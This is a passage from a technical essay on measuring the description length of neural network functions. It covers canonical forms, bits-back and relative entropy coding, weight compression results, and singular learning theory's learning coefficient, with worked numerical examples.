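A better reply is to remove the choice with a canonical form, a rule that picks one representative from each set of equivalent weight vectors. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the rule might delete dead units, merge duplicates, scale every unit's incoming weights to length one, and sort the units. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) instead chooses the scales that make the weight vector as short as possible, then sorts units by the length of their weight vectors. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) sorts units by bias. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) uses approximate algorithms to match units to those of a reference network, so it fixes the order only approximately.

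Sorting shortens a file only if the code also leaves out codewords for unsorted lists, for instance by storing the differences between successive sorted values. A plain list of 16-bit numbers takes the same space in any order. Instead of sorting, practical compressors often choose an order that they can compress well. *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune* (Martinez, Shewakramani and colleagues, 2020) reorders units so that similar weights fall into the same group, which helped shrink the image classifier ResNet-50 by a factor of about 31, to 3 MB. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (Lamaakal, 2026) reorders units so that each layer resembles the one before it, then stores mainly the differences. Its file also records the reordering so that the decoder can restore the original order, even though the order has no effect on the function.

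Canonical forms work best for symmetries that hold at every weight setting, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls universal. These include permutation, rescaling and changes of basis. Another is shifting the key bias in an attention head, a vector added to every key. This changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the output of the softmax that follows, so a canonical form can set the key bias to zero. For rotations, He and colleagues rotate a weight matrix $W$ until $W^\top W$ is diagonal. This leaves the sign of each axis undetermined, so they send one extra bit per dimension.

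Dead and duplicate units are harder to remove because they occur only at particular weight settings. The simplifying algorithm from the previous section removes them all in tanh networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks have equivalences that no known rule covers.

Canonical forms do not handle directions in which the function changes only slightly. If two units are almost identical, the function depends strongly on the sum of their outgoing weights and hardly at all on the difference. Changing the difference still changes the function slightly, so the settings before and after the change have different canonical forms. Finding a nearby setting in which units merge exactly can be very hard. *Computational Complexity of Detecting Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether moving each weight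 by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce the number of units needed to a given value, even for tanh networks with one hidden layer. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently, although typical cases may be easy and a simple greedy method gives an upper bound on the number of units needed.

These approximate equivalences can save far more space than exact ones. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, started from a 208.5 MB compressed file of the language model SmolLM2-135M and searched for weights that an ordinary compressor could store in fewer bytes. Exactly equivalent weights saved 14,416 bytes, or 0.007 percent. The symmetries could save more than this, since the search was limited to patterns the compressor could use, but even a code that ignored the order of the 1,536 hidden units in each of the model's 30 feedforward layers would save only about 53 KB.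 When the search could also round weights or set small ones to zero, it saved 20.7 percent and changed accuracy on five test tasks by about half a percentage point at most.

Rounding lets a single-vector code benefit from approximate equivalence, but because it treats each weight separately, it cannot take full advantage of cases like the two similar units, where only a combination of weights matters. Zhou and colleagues correct for some of what compression misses by defining complexity as compressed size minus remaining structure. They add random noise to the non-zero weights and subtract bits for neighbouring vectors that the prior also makes probable, so their measure already counts a region of weight space instead of a single vector.

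### The eight-unit network under a better code

The eight-unit network from the previous section shows how much the description length depends on the code. Each unit has 16 bits of incoming weight and 8 bits of outgoing weight, and counting equivalent settings under a uniform prior gave at most 90.2 bits for a function that needs two units. A sparse code can describe the same function with a single weight vector in 51.2 bits. It uses $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits for the number of units in use, which ranges from zero to eight, and 48 bits for the weights of the two units.

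The uniform count is larger because it includes bits for idle units. An idle unit's incoming weights can take any value and add no bits, but its outgoing weight must be exactly zero, which has probability $2^{-8}$ under a uniform prior. Six idle units therefore add 48 bits to the 48 for the units in use. The units in use can occupy different positions, which subtracts 5.8 bits.

The two figures come from different priors, so this does not refute the volume view. Any prefix code implies a prior that gives each message of $\ell$ bits a probability of $2^{-\ell}$, and Zhou and colleagues use a similar construction to turn a compression scheme into a prior. The sparse code's prior is uniform over the number of units and, given that number, over their weights. Under this prior, the total probability of all the equivalent settings corresponds to 50.2 bits. The saving of one bit comes from the two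 orders in which the sender could list the units. Messages that include idle units contribute less than 0.02 bits.

| Units needed | One vector, sparse code | Volume, uniform prior, at most | Volume, sparse prior, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 195.2 | 176.7 | 179.9 |
| 6 | 147.2 | 145.7 | 137.6 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 117.3 | 94.6 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 64.0 | 3.2 |

Under the sparse prior, the volume code is never longer than the code for one vector, as the inequality between them requires. Almost all of the difference comes from the bits that encode the order of the units, so a sparse code that also sorted the units would be nearly as short as the volume code. However, when a function needs all eight units, the sparse prior gives a longer volume code than the uniform prior, because it uses 3.2 bits to specify that all eight are needed.

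For the two-unit function, changing the prior shortens the volume code by 40 bits. Counting all the equivalent vectors instead of one saves 101.8 bits under the uniform prior but only one bit under the sparse prior. The prior matters more the further the network's width exceeds what the function requires. For this function, a ninth hidden unit would add 7.6 bits to the uniform count but only 0.15 bits to the sparse code.

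## The view that total prior probability is the description length

On the second view, a function's description length is its volume code length, $-\log_2 P(f)$, where $P(f)$ is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that compute $f$. A number of bits is a description length only if someone could send a message of that size, but $P(f)$ is a sum over weight settings that nobody can list. Two coding schemes avoid this problem. In bits-back coding, the sender transmits an ordinary weight vector but uses the choice among equivalent vectors to carry other data. In relative entropy coding, the sender transmits the position of a suitable vector in a random list that the receiver also has.

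### Getting the bits back

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) consider a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs of a training set, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, then corrections to the network's predictions. They argue that sending every weight at the same fine precision is "a terrible waste of bits", because the predictions hardly depend on the exact values of some weights.

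In their scheme, training produces a probability distribution $Q$ over weight vectors instead of a single vector. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior $P$ and a fine grid of weight values.

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a weight vector $w$ from $Q$. This uses up $-\log_2 Q(w)$ bits of the string.
2. The sender encodes $w$ with the prior, in $-\log_2 P(w)$ bits, and then encodes the corrections.
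3. The receiver decodes both and so obtains the correct outputs. With the whole training set available, the receiver runs the sender's training algorithm and arrives at the same $Q$.
4. Knowing $Q$ and $w$, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

The bits in the first step only need to look random, as the contents of a well-compressed file do. The sender can use a file that the receiver needs anyway, and the choice of $w$ then delivers $-\log_2 Q(w)$ bits of it at no extra cost. Subtracting these bits and averaging over $Q$ gives the net cost of the weights:

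$$\sum_w Q(w)\big[-\log_2 P(w) + \log_2 Q(w)\big] \;=\; \sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the scheme to work by Wallace in 1990 and credit Hinton and van Camp with naming it.

The fineness of the grid has almost no effect on the net description length. Suppose a network has one weight with a uniform prior, and every value in one sixteenth of the range works equally well. At 16 bits of precision, that interval contains $2^{12}$ grid values, so the sender sends 16 bits and the receiver recovers 12. At 32 bits, the sender sends 32 and the receiver recovers 28. The net description length is 4 bits in both cases.

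### The smallest net cost for a set of weights

Suppose the sender only wants to convey that the weights lie in some set $A$, such as the fibre of $f$. Any $Q$ that picks only from $A$ will do, and the question is which one costs least. Let $P_A$ be the prior restricted to $A$ and rescaled to add up to one, so that $P_A(w) = P(w)/P(A)$. Substituting $P(w) = P_A(w)\,P(A)$ into the divergence gives

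$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_A) \;-\; \log_2 P(A).$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P_A$. The smallest net code length is therefore $-\log_2 P(A)$, and the sender achieves it by choosing among the equivalent vectors in proportion to their prior probability. When $A$ is the fibre of $f$, this minimum is the volume code length.

In the network $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$ with weights in $\{-1, 0, 1\}$, specifying any weight vector takes 3.17 bits. If the function is $x$, the sender can use one bit of another file to choose between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the net description length is 2.17 bits. If the function is zero, the choice among five settings can encode 2.32 bits of the other file, so the net length is 0.85 bits. A sender who used only two of those five settings would encode only one bit, for a net length of 2.17 bits.

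Scherlis and Belrose apply the bits-back argument to the region around a trained vector, with $Q$ uniform over the region. Under a uniform prior, the resulting description length is exactly $-\log_2 P(A)$. Under a Gaussian prior it is longer, because the sender picks improbable vectors as often as probable ones.

The best $Q$ for describing a function is different from the best $Q$ for describing the training data. Honkela and Valpola show that the whole message, corrections included, is shortest when $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior, which weights each vector by its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. The posterior usually covers many functions that fit the data. It compresses the data better than any one of them, but it doesn't identify which one the sender meant.

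### Training networks to have cheap weights

Hinton and van Camp used the net cost as a penalty during training. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution and trained its mean and width. If this Gaussian has the same centre as the prior and is one eighth as wide, the weight adds 2.3 bits to the penalty. At one sixteenth of the prior's width it adds 3.3 bits, and at the full width it adds none. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep the full width and add nothing, as in the volume count for idle units.

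They tested the method by training a network with 521 weights on only 105 peptide molecules, to predict each molecule's effectiveness from 128 measurements. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network without the penalty and 0.317 for the best network trained with ordinary weight decay.

However, the network with the shortest total message was useless because it predicted only about as well as guessing the average. All its weights except the output bias had the same negative value. Hinton and van Camp avoided this solution by phasing in the penalty, but they called it a "serious embarrassment" either for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing weights. The problem may lie in their way of describing weights, which gives each weight independent noise. As they point out,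 this overstates the description length when only a combination of weights matters. A distribution with correlated noise might have shortened the message for the useful network.

A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, used volume more directly. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays below a tolerance. They approximated the region by a box centred on the weight vector, with edges parallel to the weight axes. If the box extends a distance $\Delta_i$ on either side of weight $i$, the penalty is

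$$B = \sum_i -\log \Delta_i ,$$

which is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. They interpreted $B$ as the number of bits needed to describe the weights, since a weight with a wide interval needs few digits. Computing the penalty and its gradient takes about as long, up to a constant factor, as ordinary training.

In one experiment, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and the noise made an error rate below 9.27 percent impossible. Ten conventionally trained networks exceeded this limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained to find flat minima exceeded it by at most 0.25. Training had switched off all but one hidden unit in the flat-minimum networks. This fits the counting argument, because the weights of unused units can vary freely, which widens the box. The journal article *Flat Minima* (1997) gives a fuller, Bayesian version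 of the argument.

The box has the same limitation as independent noise. If two weights can vary widely as long as their sum stays fixed, the region is a long diagonal strip, and a box with edges parallel to the axes covers little of it. The penalty also measures $\Delta_i$ in units of weight instead of comparing it with a prior, so rescaling the weights changes the penalty.

Boxes and Gaussians around one trained vector also leave out its symmetric copies elsewhere in weight space. For a layer of 64 tanh units, this omission adds about 360 bits to the description length. Honkela and Valpola consider leaving out the copies an advantage when comparing models, because the full sum raises a model's probability for having many copies even though only one is used in practice. The choice matters little when comparing functions within one architecture, since the omission adds the same number of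 bits for nearly all of them.

### When there is nothing else to send

Bits-back coding only saves space if the sender has other data to transmit. *Minimal Random Code Learning* describes a second difficulty with using it to store a network. In Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the receiver needs the training outputs to reconstruct $Q$, but a stored network normally has to work without its training data.

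Exact equivalence avoids the second difficulty, because a weight vector determines its function, which determines the fibre and so the prior restricted to it. In the small example, a receiver who gets (−1, −1) knows that the function is $x$ and that the only alternative was (1, 1), so no training data is needed. In a large network the receiver can't compute the whole fibre, but can still recover choices among known symmetries. A region around a trained vector is harder to recover, because the receiver can't tell where its centre was from one vector drawn from it.

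The need for other data matters less when there are many items to send. The choice of weights for one network can carry part of the description of the next, so only the first needs bits from elsewhere. A large network can also be divided into parts and encoded in the same way. But a sender with a single small network and nothing else to send gets no benefit from bits-back coding, and one could object that $-\log_2 P(f)$ is then an accounting device and not the length of any message.

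### A shared random list

The second scheme avoids this objection. Before training, sender and receiver agree on an endless list of weight vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, each drawn independently from the prior. In practice, both run the same pseudorandom number generator with the same seed. After training, the sender finds the first vector in the list that computes $f$ and transmits its position $N$. The receiver generates the list up to that position and uses the vector there.

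Each vector in the list computes $f$ with probability $P(f)$, so the average position is $1/P(f)$. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 N] \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)}.$$

A prefix code for whole numbers needs slightly more than $\log_2 N$ bits, because the receiver also has to know where the number ends. Flamich (2024), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, describes a code for which the average length is at most

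$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} \;+\; \log_2\!\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + 1\Big) \;+\; 2 \ \text{bits},$$

provided that sender and receiver know the average of $\log_2 N$ in advance. In the eight-unit network of the previous sections, a single weight vector takes 192 bits under the uniform prior, and a function that needs two units has a volume code length of about 90 bits. Its position in the list takes about 99 bits. Here the message itself is short, and the receiver doesn't have to recover anything from it.

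The list contains no information about $f$, because the sender and receiver fix it before training. Flamich leaves the seed out of the code length because it takes only 32 or 64 bits. The position, the generator and the architecture together form a program that computes $f$. The message therefore gives an upper bound on $K(f)$, up to a constant, as a compressed weight file does.

The search makes this scheme impractical. For the two-unit function, the sender would have to test about $10^{27}$ vectors on average, which would take over 40 billion years at a billion tests per second. Each additional bit of volume code length doubles the average number of tests. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the initialization distribution has a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the region around the trained language model Pythia 31M where behaviour is nearly identical.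 The receiver would face the same problem if the generator had to produce every earlier vector to reach position $N$, but some generators can jump straight to it.

### Relative entropy coding

The shared list is a special case of relative entropy coding (also called channel simulation or reverse channel coding), which transmits a random draw from a distribution $Q$ using shared randomness from a distribution $P$. *Minimal Random Code Learning* cites a theorem by Harsha and colleagues for the general case, in which $Q$ depends on data that only the sender has. If $Q$ averages to $P$ over the data sets the sender might have, no scheme can use fewer bits on average than the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. Some scheme comes within a logarithmic term of this limit.

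The simplest such scheme is rejection sampling. The sender goes through the list and accepts each vector with probability proportional to $Q(w)/P(w)$. For most choices of $Q$, this takes more bits than the divergence, because a few vectors with a very high ratio make the sender reject almost all the others. When $Q$ is the prior restricted to a fibre, the ratio is $1/P(f)$ everywhere on the fibre and zero elsewhere, so the logarithm of the highest ratio equals the divergence. The sender then accepts the first vector that computes $f$, which is the scheme described above.

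Flamich proves that the running time of any general-purpose method that selects from a shared list must grow faster than exponentially with the amount of information sent. Faster methods have to exploit special structure, and Flamich develops some for distributions over a single number where the ratio of the distribution to the prior has only one peak.

*Minimal Random Code Learning* makes the search feasible by dividing the weights at random into blocks and searching each block separately. The method trains a Gaussian $Q$ for every weight and limits each block's divergence from the prior $P$ to a small number of bits. At 16 bits, the sender generates $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ candidates for the block from $P$, picks one with a probability proportional to $Q/P$, and records its index. Training then continues on the remaining blocks, so they can compensate for a poor choice.

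For LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the sender used 20 bits per block. The file shrank from 1,720 kB to 3.03 kB, and the test error went from 0.7 to 0.69 percent. The compressed file holds about 1,200 blocks, each chosen from about a million candidates, so the sender searched some 1.3 billion candidates in total. Searching for all the weights at once would have required about $2^{24{,}000}$ candidates. The image classifier VGG-16 shrank from 60 MB to 384 kB, and its error rose from 6.5 to 6.57 percent.

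At a similar test error, the method produced smaller files than earlier methods that encode one fixed weight vector. With an error of about 1 percent, LeNet-5 took 1.52 kB, compared with 2.3 kB for the best earlier method. But the new method also forced random groups of weights to share a value, which typically improves compression by a factor of about 1.5. Weight sharing could therefore account for the whole advantage on LeNet-5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of coding a region of weights. The advantage was larger on VGG-16, where the best earlier file with a comparable error was 642 kB, at 8.6 percent error.

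Flamich and colleagues later applied relative entropy coding to networks that represent data. To compress an image, they train a small network to map each pixel's coordinates to its colour, then send a random draw from the distribution over the network's weights. These networks have only tens of thousands of weights. Flamich reports that the method outperformed much more complex systems at compressing images, audio, video and protein structures.

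### Rotations in language models

He et al. applied bits-back coding to language models with up to 13 billion weights. They used only the rotations that the pruning method SliceGPT introduces, rather than counting the whole fibre.

Each block of a transformer has an attention layer and a feedforward layer, and skip connections add each layer's input to its output. Because of these connections, rotating the vectors at one point in the stack of blocks requires rotating them everywhere else. SliceGPT inserts an extra matrix into each skip connection to allow a different rotation at each point. It then chooses rotations that concentrate the important information in a few dimensions and deletes the other dimensions. The vectors after each attention layer and each feedforward layer of the pruned model can be rotated again in any way without changing the function it computes, up to rounding, if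 the neighbouring matrices are adjusted to compensate.

The encoder treats the file as a stack of bits, adding to the end and removing from the end.

1. It first rotates the model into a standard orientation, the canonical direction, in which $W^\top W$ is diagonal for the output matrix $W$ of each attention and feedforward layer.
2. It writes the embedding matrix, which converts words into vectors, to the file. This provides the initial bits.
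3. When it reaches an output matrix $W$ with $d$ columns, it removes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers from the end of the file and arranges them into a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of that matrix define a rotation $R$. The encoder writes the $d$ eigenvalues back, so the file is now shorter by $d(d-1)/2$ numbers.
4. It writes the rotated matrix $WR$ to the file, along with $d$ bits that record the signs of the eigenvectors, and goes on to the next matrix.

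The decoder works backwards from the end of the file. It reads $WR$ and computes the eigenvectors of $(WR)^\top WR$, which give $R$ because $W^\top W$ was diagonal. It undoes the rotation, rebuilds the symmetric matrix from $R$ and the eigenvalues, and puts the removed numbers back at the end of the file. Those numbers are weights from earlier in the model, which it decodes next.

Each rotation therefore saves one number for every independent direction of rotation. When SliceGPT keeps 80 percent of the dimensions of 4,096-dimensional vectors, each rotation saves about 5.4 million numbers, or 10.7 MB at 16 bits per number.

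Rounding makes the recovered rotation slightly inexact. In many bits-back schemes, one such error would corrupt the rest of the file, because the decoder could no longer find where each number starts. He and colleagues give every number the same length, so an error affects only a few values, and they store corrections for the largest errors. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.12. Accuracy on three other tasks went up about as often as it went down.

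### Predicted and measured savings

He and colleagues predicted the saving by counting the numbers in a block. Let $D$ be the original length of the vectors and $r$ the fraction that SliceGPT keeps. They count six weight matrices of $rD^2$ numbers each and two skip matrices of $(rD)^2$ each. Two rotations save about $(rD)^2$ numbers, so the relative saving is

$$\frac{(rD)^2}{6rD^2 + 2(rD)^2} = \frac{r}{6+2r}.$$

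For $r$ between 0.7 and 0.8, this is about 10 percent. The table breaks down the measured savings of 3 to 5 percent, which are relative to the original model's size:

| Model | 20% of dimensions removed | 25% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| OPT-13B | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

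The measured savings were 4.1 to 5.3 percent relative to the pruned model, which is also the baseline for the prediction. He and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the embedding and output layers, which the formula leaves out and the rotations don't shorten. These layers make up the largest share of the smallest model, which explains why its savings were the lowest.

A larger part of the gap comes from assuming that each block has six equal matrices. The feedforward layers of OPT models are four times as wide as the vectors between layers, so their two matrices hold as many numbers as eight attention matrices. Each block then has $12rD^2$ numbers plus the skip matrices, and the predicted saving falls to $r/(12+2r)$, or 5.2 to 5.9 percent. Llama-2-7B has three narrower feedforward matrices with nearly the same total. The sizes of the pruned models confirm the corrected count. Under this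 count, removing 20 percent of the dimensions should shrink each block by 9.3 percent, and the measured reductions were 9.2 to 9.5 percent. If the six matrices were equal, each block would have grown by 1.3 percent because of the added skip matrices.

### How much exact symmetry is worth

Even this saving depends on redundancy that SliceGPT introduced. The two skip matrices add $2(rD)^2$ numbers to each block, and bits-back coding recovers about half as many. An ordinary transformer has no such matrices and far less exact symmetry. In a transformer whose vectors have 4,096 entries and whose blocks each have 32 attention heads of 128 entries, a change of basis between queries and keys frees $128^2$ numbers per head. Another between values and outputs frees the same number. Together these are about 0.5 percent of the block's weights. Permutations save much less, about 0.03 percent of the compressed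 file in Koike-Akino's example.

A single-vector code could also make these savings. In the canonical direction, the columns of $W$ are orthogonal, so a code designed for such matrices could omit the same $d(d-1)/2$ numbers. Bits-back coding is convenient because it works with an ordinary list of 16-bit weights, but for known exact symmetries it gives no shorter a code than a good canonical form does.

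The volume code can be much shorter than a single-vector code when many weight settings compute nearly the same function and no simple rule picks out one of them. Practical methods achieve only part of this saving. *Minimal Random Code Learning* gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Retraining the remaining blocks helps, but a block's code length still doesn't reflect how far later blocks could compensate for it. To take full advantage of this compensation, a code would need a $Q$ that follows the shape of the region, and a way to find a draw from $Q$ in the shared list without an exponential search.

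## The view that the rate at which volume shrinks is what counts

For continuous weights, the volume code length grows without limit as the tolerance tightens. Neither bits-back coding nor relative entropy coding determines which tolerance to use. The third view avoids this choice by measuring how fast the code length grows. This view comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

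### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss of a weight vector $w$, meaning how much worse it predicts than the best weights do, averaged over the data distribution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior mass of the weights with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. Watanabe proved that if $K$ is analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small $\varepsilon$

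$$V(\varepsilon) \;\approx\; c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number from 1 up to the number of weights, and $c$ is a constant. Taking logarithms gives the code length:

$$-\log_2 V(\varepsilon) \;\approx\; \lambda\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;-\; (m-1)\log_2\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;-\; \log_2 c.$$

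The first term eventually outgrows the others, so halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a local version of $\lambda$ that counts only the weight vectors in a small ball around one trained vector.

In a regular model, different weight settings always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. The region within the tolerance is then an ellipsoid whose width in each of the $d$ directions is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The curvature of the loss affects only $c$.

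Degeneracy lowers $\lambda$. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to the exponent, because the region keeps its full width in that weight's direction. If only $r$ independent directions matter and the loss is quadratic in all of them, $\lambda = r/2$. For squared error, $\lambda$ is half the functional dimension, because the loss grows as the square of the change in the output. The seven-weight ReLU network described earlier had a functional dimension of five at one setting and two at another, so $\lambda$ is 2.5 at the first and 1 at the second. A regular model with seven weights would have $\lambda = 3.5$.

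*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives exact values of $\lambda$ for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network has 18 weights, so $d/2$ is 9. In one solution, it represents the six inputs as directions that form a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the network's output, and $\lambda$ is 8.5. In another solution, five inputs form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. The sixth input's three weights are then free, which lowers $\lambda$ to 7.

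Counting free directions is not always enough. If the loss grows as $w^4$, the weights within the tolerance form an interval with a half-width of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the weight adds a quarter to $\lambda$ instead of a half. The second derivative at the minimum is zero, and a count of curved directions would treat this weight as free. Carroll's introduction, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses a loss of this kind to argue that the volume exponent is the right generalization of dimension. (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for $\lambda$.)

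### Three losses on a square

Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior over the square, and let $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region within the tolerance is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon$ and the square's area is 4, so the disc fills a fraction $\pi\varepsilon/4$ of the square. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is 1 and there is no logarithmic factor, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$.

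For $w_1^2$, the region is the strip where $|w_1| \le 0.01$. It fills a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the square, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

For $(w_1w_2)^2$, the region is the cross from the $a \cdot b \cdot x$ example, where $|w_1w_2| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $|w_1|$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, any value of $w_2$ will do. Otherwise $|w_2|$ can be at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|w_1|$. The fraction is therefore

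$$\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1}\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{u}\,du \;=\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1 + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the 1 in the bracket becomes negligible. What remains is $\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

| Loss | Fraction of the square at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Bits at $10^{-4}$ | Bits at $10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
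|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.0000785 | 13.6 | 26.9 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 0.01 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$ | 0.056 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 1/2 | 2 |

The logarithm's effect fades slowly as the tolerance shrinks. For the cross, halving the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ adds 0.41 bits instead of the 0.5 that $\lambda$ alone would give, and halving it from $10^{-12}$ still adds only 0.47.

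The constant $c$ can matter more than $\lambda$ at a practical tolerance. The loss $(1000\,w_1)^2$ also has $\lambda = 1/2$, but its strip is a thousand times narrower and takes 16.6 bits at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, three more than the disc, whose $\lambda$ is twice as large. The strip has the shorter code only at tolerances below about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The factor of 1,000 affects local volume at a fixed tolerance but not $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ has the advantage of staying the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights, as Lau and colleagues prove.

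When the loss is a product of even powers, such as $w_1^{2k_1}w_2^{2k_2}$, $\lambda$ is the smallest of the numbers $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of weights that attain this minimum. For example, $w_1^2w_2^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a change of variables can bring any analytic loss into this form locally, although the calculation must then include how the change stretches volume. Finding the change of variables is hard for most networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no non-linear step between them, and for some networks with one hidden layer. For other networks with one hidden layer, there are only upper bounds.

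### A two-part code built from volumes

Urdshals and colleagues use volume to build a two-part code for $n$ observations. The sender and receiver share a model that maps each weight setting to a probability distribution over possible observations.

1. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they agree on a finite net of distributions. Every distribution that the model can express lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from some member of the net.
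2. They give each member a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of a fraction of weight space, namely the fraction whose distributions lie within $\varepsilon$ of that member.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and transmits the codeword of the nearest member of the net.
4. The sender then transmits the data, encoded with that member.

The neighbourhoods in the second step can overlap, so the code lengths are approximate. Urdshals and colleagues argue that spacing the net carefully keeps the error small. The codeword specifies a distribution rather than a weight vector, so the sender uses no bits to choose among equivalent weights.

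The amount of data determines the best tolerance. Because the sample is finite, even the best-fitting distribution differs from the true one by a divergence of order $1/n$. A much finer net would lengthen the codeword without shortening the rest of the message. A net $g$ times coarser would save only about $\lambda\log_2 g$ bits on the codeword, while adding a number of bits proportional to $g$ to the encoded data. The best tolerance is therefore of order $1/n$, and substituting it into the volume formula gives

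$$R_n \;=\; \lambda\log n \;-\; (m-1)\log\log n \;+\; O(1).$$

The redundancy $R_n$ is how much longer the message is than it would be with a code based on the true distribution. For a regular model with 1,000 weights, $\lambda$ is 500, and the leading term of $R_n$ for a million observations is about 9,970 bits. If $\lambda$ were 100, the leading term would be about 1,990 bits.

Watanabe had already found the same terms in the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the data's probability under the model, averaged over the prior before taking the logarithm. Levine derives the regular case and states the general theorem. The free energy is also the net length of a bits-back message that uses the Bayesian posterior, so the simpler two-part code is longer by only a bounded number of bits, however much data there is. According to the same theory, a Bayesian learner's average excess loss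 on new data is about $\lambda/n$.

The formula also shows when a more complex solution gives a shorter total message. With a loss of $L$ per observation, the leading terms of the total message length are $nL + \lambda\ln n$ in natural units. In the toy network of Chen and colleagues, the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon 0.04819. If these losses are in natural units, the hexagon's better fit outweighs the extra $1.5\ln n$ from its complexity term once there are more than about 445 observations.

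The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the model can express the true distribution exactly. It also requires a bounded weight space, an analytic loss, a finite number of possible observations, and a minimum probability for each observation under every weight setting. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each stretch of text that fills a model's context window as one observation, which makes independence more plausible during pretraining. Their framework does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also does not offer a practical compressor, because building the codewords would require knowing the volumes.

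### From volume to bits per weight

A separate and less formal argument connects $\lambda$ to quantization on an evenly spaced grid. If the spacing is $h$, all the settings that round to the same grid point form a cell with a volume of about $h^d$. To keep the loss within the tolerance, the cell around the trained weights should lie inside the region of volume $V(\varepsilon)$. Urdshals and colleagues replace this requirement with the weaker one that the cell's volume should be no larger than the region's. Setting the two volumes equal and ignoring constants gives the number of bits per weight:

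$$b \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

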